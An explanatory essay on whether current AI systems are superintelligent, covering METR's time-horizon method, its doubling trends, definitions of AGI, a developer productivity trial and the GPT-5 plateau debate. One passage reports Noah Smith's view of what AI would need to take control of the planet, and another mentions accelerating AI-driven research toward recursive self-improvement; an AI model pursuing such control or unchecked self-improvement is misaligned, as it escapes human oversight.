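# Are current AI systems superintelligent or merely useful, and what does their rate of progress tell us?

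## The level of AI capability, its slope, and how long the slope lasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 mostly means large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and then from practice on problems, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. People who use the same models disagree about what they are. Some think superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, has already arrived. Others think the models are useful tools with odd gaps in their abilities. Still others care less about what the models can do today than about how quickly that is changing and whether the change will continue.

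Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different tasks, so people can report honestly on what they have seen and still reach opposite verdicts. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, ranks as perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same week METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that it had asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In 2025 an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and the shop lost money.

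### Level, slope and durability

People in this dispute often conflate three questions: how capable AI systems are now (the capability level), how fast that level is rising (the slope), and how long it will keep rising at the measured rate (the slope's durability).

People can agree on the current level of AI capability and still disagree about how fast it will grow and for how long. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it, regardless of how long the model takes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in January 2026, the strongest model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks of about five hours. Suppose three people accept that figure. Anna expects the task length to double every seven months, and Ben expects every four. Clara agrees with Ben about the rate but thinks the doubling will stop after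 a year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Ben | 5 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Clara | 5 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |

All three agree on the current level. Ben and Clara also agree on the slope, and for a year every measurement will fit both forecasts equally well. Until then, they can only argue about what causes the doubling and whether that cause will run out. Ben's 320 hours is eight working weeks. Anna and Clara forecast fairly similar levels after two years, though they disagree about both the slope and how long it will last.

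The two doubling times come from the real record. Williams gives roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. Cotra, who works at METR and knew the level as well as anyone, still got the slope wrong. In January her median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. A model released two and a half months after the five-hour one came out at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she thought her forecast much too conservative. In 2022, a group of expert forecasters with proven records made a bigger mistake of the same kind. Williams recalls that they put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025.

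A low level of capability also doesn't imply a shallow slope. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that many sceptics see that AI is worse at social judgement or strategy than at coding and conclude that it is not improving in those areas. He is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, but it takes separate evidence to show that the improvement is fast. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

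The slope can change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

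Even a doubled slope doesn't tell us how long it will last. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) concludes that AI is better at AI research than he had realised (level) and improving faster than he had realised (slope), so he strongly shortens his estimate of the time until AI does all of that research. But he moves only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that point. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and a company with a million AI researchers could still have too few machines to run their experiments. The doubling so far shows that such a shortage doesn't have to slow progress immediately, but it could still do so later.

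The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced the same problem with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the law to estimate when machines would match the raw processing power of a brain, but he thought it had little predictive power beyond about the next fifteen years. Processors might keep doubling in speed after 2012, he wrote, but nobody could use the law to argue that they would. Forecasters would have to consider what was physically feasible instead, and accept more uncertainty about dates. He also noted that the trend depended on research spending, which had grown for years but would eventually level out. Both cautions apply to AI, where forecasts of the next few years rest on a few years of measurements.

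### What "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean

Anyone can try current AI systems to judge how capable they are, but we can't say whether they are superintelligent until we define the word.

Bostrom's 1998 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* also requires both a large margin over humans and breadth across virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligent, although they achieve things that no individual can, partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields; the scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation.

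The economist Noah Smith sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Already Here, Today*, an essay that Asia Times republished in 2026, Smith points out that AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, hold expertise in every subject at once and work without sleep, none of which a human can do. Smith adds the further condition that the systems now handle language, concepts and patterns about as well as people do, with a computer's speed and memory on top. Without that condition, a pocket calculator would also qualify, since it too does what no human can.

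The systems of 2026 are superintelligent by Smith's definition but not by Bostrom's, because a system whose test designs are useless to the people who asked for them does not greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain. Both verdicts are consistent with every known fact about the models. A reader of Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, objected that people don't usually use the word "superintelligence" for an intelligence well below human level at many common-sense tasks. That seems right as a description of usage. The looser usage also has a drawback, because people worry about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense on account of what such an intellect could do. Smith himself thinks that present AI could take control of the planet only if it also had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and an automated supply chain for making more AI.

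Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding idea than superintelligence. It roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is, which the term now tends to blur. Calculators are superhuman at a narrow task, for example, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality is the only test, AGI has existed for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that people would come to see the models of that time as the first real examples of AGI, much as they now see the slow and unreliable ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

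Stricter definitions add a standard of performance. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they check with the kinds of tests psychologists use to measure separate human abilities. They judged the AI of 2025 to be narrower than educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. A few months later in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks required competence at "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and concluded that AI had met this standard.

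Philosophers replying in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were not persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss human tasks that involve a body as an anthropocentric demand. Tim Maudlin argued that good output alone can never prove intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence at all. Maudlin may be correct, but his objection concerns what goes on inside the machine, and what matters for jobs, science and safety is what the machine can do.

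*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions that count task performance. It failed under a ladder of capability stages, psychological test profiles, and François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. There was too little evidence to judge it under definitions based on replacing human labour, and the remaining approach rejects the yes-or-no question. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are dated. The general lesson is less dated, which is that definitions disagree about a system whose abilities lie between the weakest standard and the strongest, and a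 large enough rise in capability would bring most of them into agreement.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general and so should not be the standard for AI. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This speed can be measured, but an employer could not tell from it whether to trust the system with the accounts.

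### Uneven systems and different kinds of task

The definitions conflict so sharply because AI systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. Smith replies that people are jagged too, since chimpanzees have better working memory and nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a weakness in judging what is worth doing matters more than losing to a chimpanzee at a memory game, because most skilled jobs require that judgement.

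Jaggedness also makes benchmark scores easy to misread. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, METR founder Beth Barnes recalls that a few years ago benchmarks put models at PhD level, while people who tried to use them for real work got little help. Her colleague David Rein adds that companies' training data resembles METR's test tasks more closely than it resembles a random sample of economically relevant work. A model with a good score may therefore be less useful in practice than the score suggests. Barnes thinks nearly all the uncertainty is about how performance carries over to the world outside the test, with only a tiny part due to statistical noise.

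How people use a model also matters. A scientist among the Noahpinion commenters found that a model did in minutes what takes a doctoral student days, but needed close supervision because it made bone-headed assumptions that no student would make. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that may take many steps towards a goal. It is unattended if no person checks or corrects its work until the work ends. An unattended agent may build on a bad assumption for the rest of the job, whereas the same assumption wastes only a few minutes under supervision.

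Differences between tasks explain a good part of the jagged profile. A well-specified task, such as proving a theorem, is self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that a person or program can check. A messy task has unclear goals, other people, missing context or slow feedback. Running a shop involves all of these. The owner may want profit or goodwill, suppliers change their terms, and the effect of a generous discount shows up weeks later, mixed with everything else. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever produced the ones that pass a check. Developers can find millions of such checks in mathematics and coding, but not in running a shop.

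For this reason, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still rising exponentially, but that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results describe the level of capability on messy tasks, but it is harder to establish how fast that level is rising. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, so he expects the same rise there, but later. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, he finds that the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times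 too long for Google, and that the gap is growing. A fixed delay and a widening gap are hard to distinguish at any one date, but they lead to very different forecasts for the 2030s.

### The positions

Four positions have grown up around these questions. They answer different ones, so a person can consistently hold more than one.

Smith argues that superintelligence is already here because AI combines human-level reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, and so outperforms any person at a great deal of mental work. Supporters of this view have to explain why the world looks so little changed. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in another Noahpinion post, answers that superintelligence "turned out to be kind of incremental".

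Others hold that the systems are useful but limited. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of this view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without being autonomous minds.

A third camp, which includes Todd, says that how fast AI is improving matters more than how capable it is now. If capabilities double every few months, what AI cannot do this year is a poor guide to what it will be able to do in two years.

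The remaining position is that the slope will not last, because recent gains come from inputs that cannot keep growing at the same pace, such as the share of computing power that developers devote to reinforcement learning. On this view, progress will slow when those inputs level off.

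## Measuring AI by the length of its tasks (March 2025)

Judging how fast AI is improving requires a measure that keeps its meaning from year to year, and benchmark percentages don't provide one. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, gives the example of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Guessing scores 25% and experts score roughly 75%. A model that scores 50% is halfway between the two, but nobody can say from that what the model can do.

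Benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Researchers then have to write a harder test, and they cannot convert scores on the old test into scores on the new one. David Rein of METR, who created GPQA, gives an example in the interview from The Transcript Desk. Researchers tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, by asking for the last word of a passage, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by asking for a short program. Writing the program is harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. His colleague Beth Barnes adds that many test designers pick tasks because current models fail them. These failures often reflect odd gaps in training, which developers soon fill, so scores rise faster than general ability.

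High scores were also a poor guide to usefulness. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that AI could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. METR attributed this to agents struggling to string many steps together, though they had the skills for most single steps. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent fails at it. Richard Ngo had already proposed rating AI by the length of the tasks it could do as well as human experts, and Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar ideas before METR made the measurements.

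### Tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of them asks for a language model that works without division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual methods. The team wrote the other 66 tasks itself because GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. Each is a single step of a software developer's work that takes between one and 30 seconds. The team finished writing these tasks before seeing how any model performed, so that it couldn't tailor them to the results.

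| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

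A computer program scores every task, and each task comes with all the information a newcomer needs, so these tasks are well-specified in the sense used in the wider dispute.

METR then timed people on the tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR staff timed the very short tasks on a custom web page, since the ordinary set-up would have added several seconds to a two-second job. The team had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so it estimated their length.

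A task's official length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the measure's main authors, estimated that ordinary averages would have made the official lengths about 25% longer.

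Leaving out the failed attempts is harder to defend. The team did so because people often failed for reasons irrelevant to AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded guessing quickly and moving on. But some people must have failed because the task was hard, and leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. When the team applied its method to the humans, their time horizon was about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task. The team thinks the hour-and-a-half figure is artificially low.

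The timings are noisy too. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, which is between 40 minutes and six hours for a two-hour task. The researchers' own estimates of task length are even noisier.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, the team based the pass mark on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

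For each agent the team then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, the team chose the h and β that best matched its passes and failures. The team gave less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that near-copies couldn't dominate the result.

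When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, so the bracket is zero and the agent's predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The formula can also be written as odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For a success rate p, it is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original March results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies that β is close to 1. An agent with a horizon of exactly one hour and a β of exactly 1 would have these chances:

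| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

According to METR, the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

Across all the models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model that sometimes managed an impressive task could still be unreliable on a moderate one. How much further the horizon shrinks at stricter standards depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a task, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines. METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from much harder tasks, because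 the fitted curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. As METR pointed out in its January note, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on METR's later suite of 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

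One possible reason is that people spent much of their time on short tasks getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. That overhead lengthens a task without making it harder for an AI.

The flat stretch matters most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, whose horizon is around four minutes. The overall trend still holds. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' underlying ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's.

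### The seven-month doubling

Finally, the team plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which the team added to the paper soon after March, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in about six years.

Across all the leading models, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The endpoints alone would suggest slightly faster growth, because o3 was above the long-run trend. The team wondered whether progress had sped up in 2024, but put little confidence in a trend drawn from only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) again gave a long-run doubling time of about seven months.

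METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, the exponential pattern comes from the data and not from the method. METR compared three growth curves. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor every year. In hyperbolic growth, its growth speeds up so sharply that it becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential curve fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the other two fitted poorly.

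The team chose not to try more elaborate curves because, with only 11 leading models to fit, a flexible curve could match the past closely and still forecast badly. It also acknowledged that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit up to 2025 couldn't show whether growth would later level off.

The doubling time lets us forecast the horizon. If the horizon is h now and doubles every d months, it will be h × 2^(m/d) after m months. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.3 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to eight hours if it doubled every four.

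| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 2.5 years |

The last column uses 167 hours because that is about a month of full-time work, the milestone METR chose.

The same arithmetic explains why METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single horizon. If every horizon in the study were ten times too long, AI would reach any given milestone only about two years later than the chart suggests, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings of seven months each. An error in the slope could cause a much longer delay. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon would delay the one-month milestone by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

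Errors in individual models' horizons also tend to be correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model looks better than it should, but the trend across models changes much less. The statistical interval of 166 to 240 days doesn't account for the more serious possibility that progress on these tasks differs from progress on the work people care about.

To test for that, the team repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was only about 70 days. The team suspected that inaccurate task lengths explained the difference. SWE-bench's annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. When METR's own contractors attempted four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weak models mostly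 solve the easiest tasks, so underestimating the length of those tasks makes weak models look less capable than they are and later progress look faster than it was. The result supports the exponential trend, but also shows how much the doubling time depends on who supplies the human times.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. No task involves other people or rival agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly doesn't change while the agent thinks. METR therefore checked whether agents did worse on less tidy tasks.

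"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" examined failed attempts by GPT-4 and the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only two of 32, which suggests that models had become better at adapting to their mistakes. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, although the tasks it failed were also harder. Agents of both generations struggled without feedback on whether they were on the right track, and they rarely looked for information. In one task that included a manual for unfamiliar software, even the agents that eventually succeeded usually started by guessing the commands and opened the manual only after an error.

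To test this more systematically, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These included whether the agent could make an irreversible mistake, whether it had limited resources, whether its surroundings changed on their own, and whether it could check its answer. Among tasks of similar length, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%.

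AI systems did worse on messier tasks, but their success rate rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, and the team found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is decent evidence against the idea that AI was improving only on tidy problems, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks were much tidier than running a shop or managing a team, and a program scored the answers to nearly all of them.

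The ratings are also biased toward factors that the researchers expected to trouble the models of the time, so they may overstate how much messiness matters in general. A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble a model. The team took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of reports, then gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, missed a file with a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer instructions made it search more widely.

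### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human two hours. The most common misreading is that an agent can work alone for that long. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent could also run for a week on something easy without having a long horizon.

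METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The horizon also covers a narrow range of work, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. According to its January note, horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some cases the method may not work at all. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's price should roughly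 indicate how many hours it takes, but price did not correlate with whether a model succeeded, and the note does not establish why.

Even within software, METR's human participants aren't doing their normal jobs. Becker compares them to skilled engineers in their first day or week at a new company, who don't yet know the code, the earlier decisions or what their colleagues would want.

How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person doing it knows the project. On a handful of real jobs that Kwa and colleagues took from one of METR's own software projects, METR's contractors needed between five and 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One job was to write simple comments in ten files, which took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. No model managed it in 30 attempts. Across these jobs, AI performance matched the contractors'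 times reasonably well, but not the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of a newcomer's work, which an experienced employee might finish in a few minutes.

For the same reasons, an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work that people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may need it with more complicated failures, which take a person longer to sort out.

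METR reports that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks means something between succeeding every time on half of them and having an even chance on each. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For about two thirds of the tasks, the agent got the same result on all six attempts. A fair coin would give six successes or six failures on only about 3% of tasks. Across METR's data as a whole, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each attempt were independent.

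So something other than length determines many of the results. A few more attempts may be enough if an agent failed by bad luck, but they won't help if it lacks a skill the task needs. A person who knows which tasks the agent can handle could get far better than 50% reliability by giving it only those tasks. But the horizon can't be used to identify those tasks, because it assigns every two-hour task the same chance of success.

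## Doubts about usefulness and forecasts from the curve (2025)

By METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a newcomer an hour. In the months around that result, METR let experienced programmers use the same model on their own projects, and they worked more slowly with it. For the rest of 2025, sceptics pointed to how little AI seemed to help in practice, and people who trusted METR's trend replied that it would soon help much more. Both sides could be right, because the doubts were mostly about how capable AI was at the time and the reply was about how fast it was improving.

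### The developer trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features from their own to-do lists.

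For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team fixed the list of tasks before flipping the coin because AI tends to write longer code and can lead people to split their work into more pieces. A study that counts lines or pieces can report a gain even when people have done no more work.

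The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. On a job that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought they had finished in 48 minutes when they had taken 71. Outside experts overestimated the savings even more, with 34 economists predicting 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

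The developers were wrong about whether AI helped, but they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and the team saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

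Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. Someone starting a small new project, or working in unfamiliar code, might save a lot of time. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because the study had only 16 developers and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is much larger than the slowdown. It also matters more for this dispute, because much of the evidence on both sides consists of people describing how useful they find AI.

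METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced task times by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

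METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had started to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. That judgement relies on what developers said in conversation, though, and the first trial gives good reason to be wary of such reports.

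### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* examined how a model with a one-hour horizon could fail to help with tasks of an hour or two. It had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written tests for their own solutions, which the agent couldn't see.

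The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without substantial further work. With a sample this small, the true success rate could still be almost 20%, but that is well below 38%.

All 15 attempts had at least three of the five types of fault METR looked for. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. These are strict projects with hundreds of contributors, and many programming jobs have lower standards. METR also used a simple agent, and a better one might have done more of this work.

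The 38% is close to the success rate of about 43% that the logistic curve predicts for a model with a 59-minute time horizon on a 1.3-hour task. The agent may even have done better than the curve predicts, because the 1.3 hours came from people who already knew the code, and a newcomer would have needed longer. So METR's chart was a good guide to whether the agent could write working code, but not to whether anyone could use the result.

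METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These figures don't fully explain why the developers in the trial got slower, since 42 minutes of repairs is still quicker than the 78 minutes needed to write the code from scratch. But METR's staff made their rough estimates by comparing each attempt with the maintainers' finished solution. A developer at work doesn't have that solution, and has to read the AI's code and find what is wrong before repairing anything.

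### GPT-5 and the case for a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised even free users PhD-level intelligence, but the model "landed with a thud", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users posted examples of it making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. This was partly due to a technical fault. ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering, but the switch failed for part of a day, so some hard questions went to the faster, weaker model.

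Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, said that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling" would lead to AGI. An academic told Fortune (2025) that the performance of single models seemed to be leveling off. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, replied that the company's scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, still held.

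In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a post summarising his New Yorker article of the same name (2025), the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport gave a reason to expect a plateau. He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances because companies had greatly expanded pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. After GPT-4, further expansion brought smaller gains. From late 2024 companies turned to post-training, which improves an already trained model at particular kinds of task. Newport compares this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. He accepts that post-training raises benchmark scores, but thinks the gains are narrower than before and make less difference to ordinary users.

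The disappointment with GPT-5 is weak evidence that progress had slowed, because the model's measured time horizon was slightly ahead of the trend. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in February, it would have reached about one hour and 40 minutes by August. GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes, though the margin of error was wide, from one hour to four and a half hours, according to a LessWrong thread by tdko.

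A model that was on trend could disappoint people because they compared it with the models released just before it. At a seven-month doubling, two months of progress lengthens the horizon by only 22%, which few people would notice in a conversation. At the same rate, the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have multiplied the horizon by about 26. Companies now release models more often, so each release feels like a smaller step even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

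Newport's explanation for the gains is harder to dismiss, because METR's tasks have results that can be checked, and post-training works best on tasks of that kind.

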